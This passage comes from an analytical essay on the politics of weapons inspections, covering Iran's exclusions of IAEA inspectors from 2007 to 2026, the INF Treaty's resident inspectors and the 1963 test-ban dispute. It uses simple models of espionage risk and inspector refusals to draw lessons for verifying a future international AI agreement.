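| Objection after notice of an inspection | No rule against it | No rule against it | Forbidden for the team named in the notice |
| Response to repeated refusal | Director General can refer it to the Board if it would impede inspections | As in the model agreement | Director-General must refer it to the Executive Council if it hampers the OPCW's work |

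Iran has applied the Additional Protocol only from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to February 2021, so its removals of inspectors in 2007, 2010 and 2023 fell under the weaker rules of the model agreement.

### The exclusions of 2007 and 2010

In December 2006 the Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran over its enrichment of uranium. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, and the same machines can enrich uranium for reactor fuel or for a bomb. The next month Iran barred 38 inspectors. Reuters' *Iran bars 38 UN atomic inspectors* quotes an Iranian news agency calling the ban a "first step" in limiting cooperation, as parliament had demanded after the sanctions. All 38 were French, British, German or Canadian, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Two Can Play at This Game* (2007), a blog post by arms control specialists.

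An anonymous Iranian diplomat gave a different reason. In Iran Watch's *Iran Bans 38 IAEA Inspectors from Nations in Support of UNSC Resolution* (2007), he accuses the barred inspectors of neglecting their proper work and behaving unprofessionally, but describes no incident. If Iran had barred the inspectors for their conduct, it is unlikely that all 38 would have come from four Western countries, or that the ban would have come within weeks of a sanctions vote.

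The IAEA asked Iran to reconsider but kept its public response mild. It told UN News (2007) that the designation of inspectors was confidential and that it was discussing Iran's request. Oneindia's *Iran bars entry to 38 UN nuclear inspectors* (2007) reports that the agency also said the ban would not hinder its monitoring of the enrichment plant. The diplomat's figures help explain this, since he said the agency had proposed more than 200 inspectors for Iran, which would have left over 160 to choose from.

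In June 2010, less than two weeks after another round of UN sanctions, Iran barred two more inspectors. Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, accused them of filing a false report and of leaking information before its official release. The dispute was about equipment that the IAEA said had gone missing from a laboratory in Tehran. The agency stood by its report and its inspectors. That September its Director General, Yukiya Amano, complained that Iran was hampering inspections by repeatedly objecting to inspectors with experience of its facilities. The IAEA objected more strongly to these refusals than to the earlier refusal of 38 inspectors because it was losing people who knew the sites.

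### The removals of September 2023

By 2023 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to the roughly 90 percent that weapons designers prefer. It was also in dispute with the IAEA over traces of uranium at places it had never declared. On 16 September 2023 it wrote to the agency to withdraw the designation of several inspectors. It had removed another inspector shortly before.

Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor, condemned the decision the same day in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (2023). He said Iran had now removed about one third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country, not one third of all the inspectors Iran had accepted. Those removed had "unique knowledge in enrichment technology" and had done essential work at Iran's enrichment plants. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, later described them as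 most of the top enrichment experts on the Iran team.

The *Joint Statement on Iran’s De-Designation of Experienced IAEA Inspectors* (German Federal Foreign Office, 2023), by France, Germany, Britain and the United States, demanded that Iran reverse the removals at once. On 4 October, Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, explained the removals by saying that the inspectors came from three European countries that had shown "harsh political behaviors", according to the IAEA's report to its Board, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023). Eslami also accused the inspectors of having "politically oriented agendas", according to Davenport (2023) in *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*. Only the second charge is about the inspectors' own conduct, and neither account mentions evidence for it.

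Grossi accepted that Iran's agreement formally permitted the removals but called them "disproportionate and unprecedented". In the report to the Board, he objected most to Iran linking inspectors to their governments' statements. He argued that if a state can punish inspectors for what their countries' diplomats say, the agency's technical work depends on other states' opinions of Iran. This is a strong argument, because IAEA inspectors work for the agency and have no control over their governments. But the practice was less new than Grossi suggested, since Iran had barred inspectors from four countries in 2007. The 2023 removals differed in how much expertise the agency lost.

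The two sides also disagreed about the law. On 31 October Grossi wrote to Eslami that the removals risked impeding inspections, using the wording of the clause on repeated refusal. Eslami replied that this claim "lacks any legal basis" and that Iran had acted within its rights, though he was looking for a way to meet Grossi's request. The clause only partly supported Grossi. It applies when a state's repeated refusal of designations would impede inspections. Iran could argue that one letter was not a repeated refusal, however many names it contained, and that inspections were continuing with other staff.

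Inspections continued after the removals, so the effect was on their quality, which is hard to measure from outside. Earlier that year, the IAEA had found particles of uranium enriched to 83.7 percent at a declared plant and had to decide whether Iran's explanation was credible. An inspector who can count containers and check seals may not know enough about centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, to judge such an explanation. Grossi called the removals a "very serious blow". The Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group that is often critical of Iran, reported in its *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2024) that they were still seriously affecting the agency's work a year later.

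The Board took no action at its next meeting, in November 2023. In June 2024 it called on Iran to reverse the withdrawals, according to a later IAEA (2024) report. That November, Grossi told the Board that Iran had agreed to consider accepting four additional experienced inspectors, a decision he welcomed in an IAEA (2024) statement. Iran had not committed to accepting them, and according to the Institute, the four could not include anyone Iran had removed.

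### How refusing a third of a team can remove every specialist

The number of inspectors a state refuses is a poor guide to the damage. Suppose an inspectorate has 24 inspectors designated for a state, six of whom specialise in enrichment, and the state refuses eight of the 24. That removes a third of the team, but the remaining 16 may be enough to visit every site on schedule.

The state knows everyone's qualifications, because the inspectorate had to supply them with each proposal, so it can refuse all six specialists and two others. If it chose the eight at random, it would remove two specialists on average, and the probability of removing all six would be 1 in 4,807.

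The state can also hide its reason for removing inspectors. If five of the six specialists come from two countries that have just voted for sanctions, it can announce that it is excluding those countries' nationals and present the loss of expertise as a side effect. The inspectorate would then have trouble proving that the state meant to remove the experts. Eslami said the inspectors Iran removed in 2023 came from a few countries, and Grossi said they were among the agency's best enrichment experts. Both descriptions were accurate, and no public evidence settles whether nationality or expertise mattered more to Iran.

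### Iran's charges of spying and leaks

Iran has also accused inspectors of spying and the IAEA of exposing Iranian scientists to assassins. In January 2012 a bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, who worked at the Natanz enrichment plant. An Iranian diplomat at the United Nations, Eshagh Al Habib, said Roshan had recently met IAEA inspectors and suggested that the killers had used information from UN bodies. The IAEA denied releasing his name.

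If Roshan met inspectors, the agency could have learned who he was, but that does not show that anybody passed the information on. An assassin could have used other sources. The Security Council had named several Iranian scientists in its sanctions lists, including Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani in 2007. He survived a bomb attack in 2010. Israel's intelligence service could also recruit informants inside Iran, as its theft of a large nuclear archive from Tehran in 2018 later showed.

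Abbasi-Davani later led Iran's atomic energy organisation, and in September 2012 he told the IAEA's General Conference that terrorists and saboteurs might have infiltrated the agency. He said that explosives had cut the power lines to the Fordow enrichment plant that August and that inspectors had asked for an unannounced visit the next morning. The IAEA had the right to make unannounced visits, and the timing does not show that its inspectors knew about the sabotage, though it might look suspicious to someone who had survived an assassination attempt.

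In October 2019 Iran stopped an IAEA inspector at the entrance to Natanz, saying that a detector had found traces of explosives, and withdrew her accreditation. The IAEA publicly disagreed with Iran's account.

In June 2025, shortly before Israel attacked, Iranian state media said that documents taken from Israel showed the IAEA passing scientists' names to the Israelis. Nobody outside Iran has publicly authenticated the documents. After the war, a member of parliament, Mahmoud Nabavian, said that Iran had found spy chips in inspectors' shoes. A hidden device is possible, given what US technicians reportedly did with UNSCOM's video equipment, but the claim carries little weight because Iran has not let independent experts examine the chips.

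Iran has a better case when it complains about confidentiality in general. The model agreement forbids the IAEA to share what it learns with any state, except for specific information that the Board needs. Yet the Board includes governments hostile to Iran, and the agency's reports to member states reach journalists quickly. Reuters and the Associated Press both quoted from a confidential report on 13 November 2026, the day the IAEA circulated it. Not all the leaks have hurt Iran, though, since it has itself collected confidential IAEA documents.

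The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026) describes a letter in which Iran complained about a new US reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. Iran stressed that nobody should disclose, misuse or exploit such information. As reported, Iran does not accuse a particular inspector in the letter. The reward would be a problem even if every inspector had behaved perfectly until then, because anyone who has worked inside Iranian plants now knows something that the US government may pay for.

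### The suspension of cooperation and the war of June 2025

On 12 June 2025, the day the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its obligations, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. Over 12 days, Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants the IAEA knew were operating.

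The first withdrawal of inspectors was the IAEA's own decision. The IAEA (2025) told its Board that by the end of June it had decided to pull all of them out for their safety, and that Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation on 2 July. Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) says Iran cited security and the agency's failure to condemn the strikes as its reasons.

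The law made designation almost irrelevant, because Iran could now keep out the whole inspectorate without objecting to individual inspectors. In September 2025 Grossi and Iran agreed on steps for resuming inspections, but Iran said its Supreme National Security Council would have to approve any access. Eslami told the IAEA's General Conference that the safeguards agreement had no provision for sites that had been attacked and remained under threat, according to an AFP report on SpaceWar.

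Grossi answered, in Scoop's *Nuclear Watchdog Chief Announces Breakthrough On Iran Monitoring*, that a domestic law could not change Iran's obligations under the NPT and that the safeguards agreement remained in force. His legal position is stronger, because the model agreement lasts as long as the state belongs to the NPT and covers all nuclear material in peaceful use, whatever condition the building is in. Eslami was right that the model agreement has no procedure for inspecting a bombed plant. That is a reason to negotiate one, but not a reason to free Iran from inspection in the meantime.

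Iran reopened some sites that the bombing had spared. Its foreign ministry said in November 2025 that inspectors had visited, and *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran*, by the Iranian news agency IMNA, quotes Grossi as welcoming access to almost all the unaffected facilities in Tehran. That conflicts with a later Associated Press report that the Bushehr nuclear power plant was the only facility inspected since the June war. In both accounts, no inspector had entered the bombed sites.

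Meanwhile, pressure on Iran was increasing. France, Germany and Britain had triggered the return of UN sanctions in August, and on 20 November the Board asked Grossi for quarterly reports on Iran's compliance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*.

### The war of 2026 and the dispute over the bombed sites

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Strikes in this second war also hit nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

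A preliminary deal between the United States and Iran seemed to promise a return to inspections that summer. On 22 June the US Vice President, JD Vance, announced that Iran would let inspectors back in and called this "a major milestone". The next day Iran's foreign ministry said it had no plans for the IAEA to inspect the damaged sites, according to Naharnet's *Iran says UN watchdog will not be allowed to inspect bombed nuclear* (2026). Grossi said the deal required access, while Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final agreement, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*.

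Iran then set further conditions. In August Eslami said inspectors could not enter damaged sites without an approved protocol for inspections under wartime conditions, according to state television (Press TV, *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established*, 2026). In November Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the US President was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities again. At the end of that month Eslami added that the agency must condemn the earlier strikes before demanding access, according to *Iran demands IAEA condemn US and Israeli strikes before inspections* (Benari, 2026).

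By then the IAEA had large gaps in its knowledge. Its last figure for Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent was 440.9 kilograms, enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month, but it had not checked Iran's stock since the June 2025 strikes. It had also never seen the new plant at Isfahan. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material.

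At a Board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". They cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*). Grossi had told the Board that the previous quarter's only inspections were at Bushehr, which the bombing had not damaged. On 7 December Eslami said that the IAEA had no inspectors in Iran and that the country's Leader had not authorised talks (Press TV, 2026, *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks*).

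The four governments and Iran were partly addressing different concerns. Showing that inspectors can safely enter a damaged building does not address Iran's worry about another attack. Inspectors would have to learn where the uranium is to verify it, and one of the four governments demanding this had bombed Iran. After what happened to UNSCOM's inspection folders, Iran can reasonably fear that a record of its surviving sites would help someone choose targets. But some of Iran's conditions, such as a condemnation of the 2025 strikes, would not make any site safer. Iran has also allowed no alternative check that would show whether the uranium is still in peaceful use.

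### Ways to limit refusals

No treaty could have forced Iran to reopen its sites during a war, but better rules could make selective removals like those of 2023 less damaging. The most obvious fix is to limit how many inspectors a state may refuse, but this would be weak by itself. In the hypothetical team of 24, a state allowed to refuse up to a quarter of the inspectors could still refuse six, enough to remove every enrichment specialist.

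The limit would have to apply to each specialty separately. If the state could refuse no more than a third of any group, it could remove two of the six specialists, leaving four. The limit would also have to cover several years, or the state could remove two specialists every January and leave none after the third round. The inspectorate would have to define its specialties before any dispute, since both sides would have an incentive to argue about who counted as an expert.

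Requiring equally qualified replacements would address the same weakness. When a state objects to an inspector, the IAEA must already propose an alternative, but the state can refuse that person too, and its agreement with the IAEA does not require the alternative to have the same skills. A stronger rule would let the refused inspector keep working until the state had accepted someone with comparable qualifications, so the state would gain nothing by delaying. The new inspector may still lack the old one's years of experience at a particular plant, even if they understand centrifuges just as well.

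The Chemical Weapons Convention offers tested wording for deadlines. Its 30-day delay stops a state from removing an inspector overnight, and its ban on objections after notice of an inspection protects the team chosen for that visit. Its requirement that states accept a sufficient number of inspectors is less useful against selective refusals, because it concerns availability and rotation, and the 16 generalists left in the example might satisfy it. However, the Director-General must also refer refusals that otherwise hamper the OPCW's work, and that broader wording would cover a complaint about lost expertise.

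All these limits create a problem for an honest state. If it has good evidence that an inspector is a spy, it should not have to keep admitting that person to a sensitive site for another month, or until it has approved a replacement. One solution would be to let the state suspend an inspector immediately if it gives its evidence in confidence to a small panel that both sides have accepted. Suspensions that the panel upheld would not count towards the limit. The panel would sometimes reject a true charge, because a state might hold back its best evidence to protect its sources. The state could keep a few refusals that it never has to explain, so that such a rejection does not become a reason to leave the treaty.

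An inspectorate can also protect itself by having more specialists designated than it needs. The IAEA could manage without the 38 inspectors it lost in 2007 because it had proposed more than 200, but in 2023 Iran removed people from a much smaller group of experts. An AI inspectorate would be closer to the 2023 case if only a few of its staff could judge a training run or model test results. It would need to recruit and train reserves before the first refusal, and propose them early enough for the inspected state to respond.

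Someone also has to enforce the limit. The IAEA's Board took about nine months to call on Iran to reverse its 2023 removal of inspectors, and Iran did not comply. A treaty could specify the response in advance, for example by letting the remaining inspectors visit more often or by requiring the state to accept additional cameras until it had approved replacements. Either measure would recover some of the lost information without waiting for a vote, although the state would still have to grant access.

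## Deciding whether to admit inspectors who might be spies

A government that admits foreign inspectors has to consider that some may work for a rival. Admitting them may still be right, because inspection is usually part of a bargain that also lets the government inspect its rival, and that access can be worth more than the secrets it might lose.

### The admission decision

Suppose state A is deciding whether to let inspectors into its data centres under an agreement with state B. Let *V* be the value to A of reciprocal assurance, meaning that A can check on B and can also show B that it is complying itself. Let *p* be the chance that somebody uses the inspection to spy, and *H* the harm to A if that happens. A should admit the inspectors if

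*V* > *p* × *H*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the assurance is worth 10 units to A, spying would do A 20 units of harm, and the chance of spying is 30 percent. The expected harm is 6, so A should let the inspectors in. If they could also see a secret that raised the harm from spying to 50, the expected harm would be 15 and A should refuse. A could reverse that answer by reducing the chance of spying below 20 percent, or by restricting access until the harm from spying fell below about 33.

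A should count only the harm from information that B could not have found out anyway. The chance of spying is much harder to estimate, because successful spies stay hidden, and the difficulty matters most when the harm would be extreme. If the harm from a leak would be 1,000, A should admit the inspectors if it puts the chance of spying at 0.5 percent and refuse if it puts it at 2 percent. No intelligence service can estimate the chance that finely. A can therefore limit what a spy could take more reliably than it can judge whether the inspectors are honest, but those limits also reduce what the inspectors can tell B.

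### Why arms control is rare

*Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman's book on how rival states cooperate, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more common than wars between states. This is puzzling because arming is expensive, and two rivals that both held back could save the money without either falling behind. Each may fear that the other will cheat in secret, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that a state could remove that fear by admitting enough inspectors. The paper argues that the transparency–security tradeoff holds states back, because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also show a rival where the state is vulnerable.

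In their model, an agreement has to meet two requirements. Under the transparency requirement, inspections must be likely enough to catch A cheating that A does better by complying. Under the security requirement, inspections must not reveal so much that B would rather attack A, or build up its own arms, than keep the agreement. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future gains, A will comply if

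[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds within one period, and *τ* is the chance that B detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the most that B can offer A for complying, *G* is what A would gain from the new weapons compared with being caught, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is A's expected loss from cheating, since the reward ends if the attempt succeeds and the weapons become known, or if it fails and B detects it. The right side is A's expected gain.

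Suppose that *λ* is 10 percent, *S* is 10, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1. The expected gain from cheating is then 5, and inspections must have at least a 44 percent chance of detecting it. If B would be tempted to attack only once inspections could detect 60 percent of attempts, any detection rate between 44 and 60 percent would support an agreement. If A's sites held other secrets that would tempt B to attack once the rate reached 30 percent, no rate would support an agreement, even though both states would be better off with one.

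In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because A could safely open up until B was certain to catch any cheating. In an appendix, they find that their main results also hold when both sides can arm, which is the relevant case for the United States and China.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because only inspectors could have checked whether factories for civilian aircraft were making bombers. Britain opposed such inspections because its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty did not want France to see the "bareness of the cupboard".

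Coe and Vaynman's theory also explains well why Iraq obstructed inspectors most at presidential palaces and at the offices of the organisation that guarded Saddam. But they go too far in concluding that he would have accepted even the most intrusive inspections if these had not endangered his regime, and that the 2003 war would then not have happened. Saddam also had reason to doubt that the United States would ever let the UN lift its sanctions, whatever inspectors found.

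They consider using a trusted intermediary to avoid the tradeoff, but both sides would have to believe that it was impartial and that the other side had not penetrated it. They cite UNSCOM as an example of penetration.

### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

New sensors and software can find violations that inspectors would miss, but Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that they can also make agreements harder to reach because they may make espionage more effective. In her account, whether a technology makes agreement easier or harder depends on how much it lets B learn without A's help, how far a state can show that it controls the information collected, and how the technology affects concealment. A satellite that photographs a data centre may spare A an inspection, while a drone that inspectors fly over the same site might show the air defences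 around it as well as its cooling equipment.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies this reasoning to an imagined agreement under which the United States and China declare in advance any AI training run that uses more than a set amount of computing. Even reports containing only totals could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures could reveal how reliable a country's computing is. One country could combine this information with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements to estimate when its rival's next model would be ready. It could also store the reports and analyse them later with better AI, so the rival has to consider what future systems might infer from them.

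Daley's main claim is that these problems make one another worse. A fears spying and restricts the data it provides, which leaves B less certain that A is complying. Politicians in B who dislike the agreement use this doubt to demand stronger proof. B then asks for more access, and A becomes more afraid of spying. Better AI analysis speeds up this cycle because B can detect more and A fears that B will infer more.

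Each step is plausible, but nobody has been able to observe the whole cycle in an AI agreement, because no such agreement exists. Daley builds the argument from the history of nuclear verification, which also suggests where the cycle can stop. In December 1987 Paul Nitze, a former chief US negotiator, defended a new missile treaty in a speech reproduced in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). He admitted that the Soviet Union might be able to hide a missile, but argued that it could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without the United States noticing, so they would have little military value. Defining what it needed to detect gave the US government an answer to critics who demanded certainty.

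That answer would be weaker for AI, because a state can use a secretly trained model as soon as training ends. Daley warns that a system that detects a forbidden run only after the model has been trained and copied gives no useful warning. He also makes the proposal conditional on both sides wanting to reduce surprises. A state that expects a lasting and decisive lead in AI gains little from warning its rival. For that state, *V* may be close to zero or negative, and no safeguard against spies would make inspection worthwhile.

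### The argument from Iraq and Iran to AI

The history of inspections in Iraq and Iran suggests a pessimistic argument about AI:

1. Governments that supply an inspectorate with staff, equipment or intelligence will exploit its access when the prize is large.
2. Inspected states know this.
3. An inspected state cannot tell an honest inspectorate from one that a rival is using.
4. AI secrets are a large prize.
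5. Inspected states will therefore refuse AI inspections, or hollow them out until they no longer show who is complying.

There is strong evidence that governments exploited inspectors' access in Iraq, but it does not show that they always will. The United States was supporting efforts to overthrow Saddam, so it had an unusual use for what it overheard. Iraq also had no inspectors in the United States to use or withdraw in response. Iran's accusations add little, because no public evidence confirms them. But spies try not to leave evidence, so the shortage of proven cases is only mildly reassuring.

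Inspected states expect spying. Coe and Vaynman cite captured recordings in which Saddam and his officials discussed whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. US officials had similar worries about inspections of their own country. In a 1951 report on disarmament, the CIA analysed which side would gain more from collateral information and recommended limiting inspections to protect American secrets. Governments seem to find it harder to recognise this fear in an opponent. Senior US officials read Iraq's obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, although some of their own analysts pointed out that Saddam might also be protecting himself.

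An inspected state often can't tell whether a rival is using the inspectorate, as with the antennas reportedly hidden in UNSCOM's equipment. But it doesn't need to know which inspectors are honest if it treats them all as spies and gives them little to steal. The argument overlooks this option, which is the main reason its conclusion does not follow.

A spy who reads training code as an assessor could learn much more valuable AI secrets than one who learns only the location and number of chips as an inspector. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) argues that states have accepted comparable risks before. Nearly all states disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Baker's optimism depends on developing ways to inspect chips without exposing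 the data on them, and these methods are still immature. AI sites are also awkward to inspect because, as Daley notes, the same group of chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

An inspection with limited access can still be useful. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman defend the omission, arguing that Iran might have rejected anything more intrusive and that imperfect monitoring can still support a deal. A narrower AI inspection might be acceptable for the same reason if it covered the step a cheating state could not avoid.

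### Inspectors at each other's missile plants, 1988–2001

The best counterexample is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987 to eliminate a whole class of missiles. A Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and also made the SS-25, a permitted missile whose first stage looked similar. For 13 years, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the plant to make sure that no more SS-20s came out, while up to 30 Soviet inspectors watched a factory in Magna, Utah, that had made motors for a banned American missile.

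Both sides expected spying. Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah predicted that the Soviet inspectors would be trained intelligence agents, according to Deseret News' *Work done 151 Russian inspectors to go home*. After another Soviet team visited a missile plant in San Diego in 1988, a senior US official told the Los Angeles Times, for *Increase in Espionage Feared*, that the ten visitors would be some of the KGB's best and promised "FBI agents hanging from the rafters".

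The Soviet government had equal reason for suspicion. Scott Ritter, who later organised UNSCOM's intelligence work, began his career as an inspector at Votkinsk. He recalls in his Truthdig memoir, *Arms Control, With a Heart*, that the US inspection agency recruited Russia specialists from intelligence posts. Many had belonged to a military mission in East Germany whose unstated job was to spy on Soviet forces there.

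Under the admission formula, each government could set the chance of spying close to 1 and still find the treaty worthwhile, because the negotiators had kept the possible harm small, mainly by keeping the resident inspectors outside the factories. At Magna, according to an official history posted online by the Federation of American Scientists, builders put a two-mile fence around the plant and made a single exit road for any vehicle large enough to carry the banned missile's longest stage. The Soviet inspectors could watch everything that left, but could look inside only the vehicles with cargo above a certain size.

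American escorts accompanied the Soviet inspectors "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more", as the US agency's director put it. The Americans at Votkinsk lived under similar restrictions. A nurse on the team wrote that 30 people shared about two and a half acres and could leave only with an escort, after asking 24 hours ahead (Federation of American Scientists).

Reciprocity made the negotiators more careful about what they asked for. The United States first proposed inspecting missile-related sites at any time and almost anywhere, but US officials later decided that they could not accept their own proposal. Nitze explained that giving Soviet inspectors the same right was not in American interests. Reciprocity also affected how inspectors were treated. According to the Federation of American Scientists history, almost all rights under the treaty applied to both sides, so Soviet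 conduct at Votkinsk influenced American conduct at Magna. Iraq had no such leverage over the governments behind UNSCOM.

The inspectors also worked openly for their own governments. The chief of the Soviet inspectors, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists history, said they were mainly senior officers with long experience of missiles. Nobody had to wonder whether a supposedly neutral official was secretly loyal to a rival, and each government could believe its own inspectors' reports. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties for *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* and found that bilateral treaties use the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time. The figure shows what states prefer, but it doesn't show that national inspectors leak less or judge better. For an AI treaty with many members, the paper recommends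 a new international organisation, partly because its findings would be harder for other states to dismiss as political.

The most serious dispute at Votkinsk was over CargoScan, an X-ray machine that the treaty let the Americans install to check that departing railcars carried only permitted missiles. The X-rays might also reveal something about the design of a permitted missile. Soviet officials objected to several of the operating procedures, including how the Americans would store its magnetic tapes. In March 1990 they sent three missiles out of the plant without letting the Americans scan them, and the US Secretary of State protested. Experts from both countries spent five days at the plant revising the procedures, and the machine was working by the end of the month.

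The affair shared some features with Daley's cycle. According to The Moscow Times (2015), Senator Jesse Helms and other opponents of the treaty had already used delays to CargoScan to argue that nobody could verify peace. The cycle stopped because both governments wanted to keep the treaty, and because the people at Votkinsk could change the procedures without giving up the scan.

The treaty succeeded for reasons besides good design. Both countries had large nuclear arsenals, so a leaked detail about a missile would not have let one overthrow the other's government, which is what Saddam feared from the United States. Soviet leaders had also decided that their military was resisting inspection mostly to hide its own waste and incompetence. Vaynman adds that political change in both countries had made each less certain that the other would cheat. She argues that such uncertainty encourages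 inspections, because a state sure that its rival will cheat sees no point in an agreement, while one sure that its rival will comply does not need inspectors.

A missile has to leave the factory through a gate, and an inspector with a tape measure can tell whether a railcar is long enough to hold one. AI chips and other hardware also pass through gates, so inspectors outside a data centre could help check how many chips it contains. But a finished model can be sent over a network, and forbidden training may run on the same chips as permitted work. INF-style inspection is therefore a good precedent for rules about hardware, but not for rules that require someone to examine a model.

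### The 1963 dispute over three or seven inspections

Negotiations for a complete ban on nuclear tests, by contrast, failed over inspections. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. By early 1963, Daley writes, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The two countries never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

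Suppose there were 20 unexplained tremors a year and inspectors picked sites at random. If one tremor was a secret test, they would have a 15 percent chance of visiting its site with three inspections, the Soviet offer, and a 35 percent chance with seven, the American offer. A state that had to test three times would face a 40 percent chance of at least one visit under the Soviet offer and 75 percent under the American one. These figures don't show how much risk is enough to deter a cheat. Daley stresses that the choice of three or seven inspections was a political judgment on both sides. American opponents of a ban could always point to ways of muffling an explosion, such as setting it off in a large underground cavity, and choose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest.

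The two governments disagreed about procedures and the wording of the treaty as well as the number of visits. A ban would have bound both countries, as INF did, but reciprocity was not enough to secure agreement. The important difference from INF was that a suspicious tremor could occur almost anywhere, so neither government could know in advance which region it would have to open to foreigners. At Magna, the Americans had months to build a fence and train the plant's employees in security. If each visit in 1963 had exposed as little as a visit to the Magna gate, four more a year would have been much easier to concede.

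Negotiators of an AI agreement could face the same dispute over how many undeclared data centres inspectors may visit. It would probably be easier to settle if they first agreed on what inspectors could see during a visit, because that determines how much the inspected state risks with each additional visit.

### How spying blurs the meaning of a refusal

Spying also does damage that the admission formula leaves out, by making it harder for rivals to work out why a state has refused inspectors. This is because past espionage gives honest states a reason to refuse too.

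In a hypothetical group of 1,000 states, 200 are cheating, and 60 percent of those cheats (120) refuse experienced inspectors. Of the 800 honest states, 15 percent (also 120) refuse because they fear spies or dislike intrusion. A state that refuses therefore has a 50 percent chance of being a cheat. If a spying scandal then leads 40 percent of honest states to refuse, honest refusals rise to 320, and the chance that a refusing state is cheating falls to 120 in 440, or 27 percent.

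| | Before the scandal | After the scandal |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating states that refuse | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Honest states that refuse | 120 of 800 | 320 of 800 |
| Chance that a refusing state is cheating | 50% | 27% |
| Chance that an accepting state is cheating | 11% | 14% |

If the verifying states kept treating every refusal as proof of guilt, they would now be wrong almost three times out of four. If they stopped reacting to refusals, cheats could refuse more safely. If 80 percent of cheats then refused, the number keeping out experienced inspectors would rise from 120 to 160, and still only 33 percent of refusals would come from cheats. This loss would fall on every state that relied on inspections, including the one whose government did the spying.

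An honest state that refuses an inspector can make its refusal easier to interpret by accepting another with the same skills. Suppose that after the scandal the inspectorate offers each refusing state an equally experienced replacement of a different nationality. If 80 percent of the 320 honest refusers accept but only 10 percent of the 120 cheats do, then 64 honest states and 108 cheats refuse again. A state that refuses twice therefore has a 63 percent chance of being a cheat, which makes a second refusal stronger evidence of cheating than a single refusal was before the scandal.

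## Choosing inspectors and using intelligence from governments

If a state refuses an inspector, the inspectorate can send an equally skilled one of another nationality only if it has one on staff. It also needs to know where to send its inspectors, and the best clues about hidden sites usually come from governments with their own reasons for watching the inspected state. After UNSCOM failed, the UN changed its rules on staff and intelligence. An AI inspectorate would need similar rules, but would find it harder to recruit experts.

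### Whom inspectors work for

An inspectorate can borrow experts from governments, hire its own staff, or let the parties to an agreement openly send their own inspectors. Borrowing is usually done by secondment, in which a government lends experts but keeps employing or paying them. UNSCOM depended on secondment because most people who understood nerve agents or ballistic missiles already worked for governments. Seconded experts bring rare skills at short notice, but their government still controls their careers.

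International civil servants work only for their organisation. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN staff to seek or accept instructions from any government, and member states promise not to influence them. Inspectors whom the parties send openly, like the Americans at Votkinsk, do not claim to be neutral.

| | Seconded expert | International civil servant | Inspector sent by a party |
|---|---|---|---|
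| Answers to | The inspectorate, and often the lending government too | The head of the inspectorate | Their own government |
| Paid by | Usually the lending government | The inspectorate | Their own government |
| Likely next job | Back with the lending government | Another international body, a home government or industry | Back with their own government |
| Main advantage | Rare skills at short notice | Findings that are harder to dismiss as partisan | Everyone knows whose side they are on |
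| Main danger | A hidden second loyalty | Too little expertise, or favours for a future employer | Open collection for a rival |

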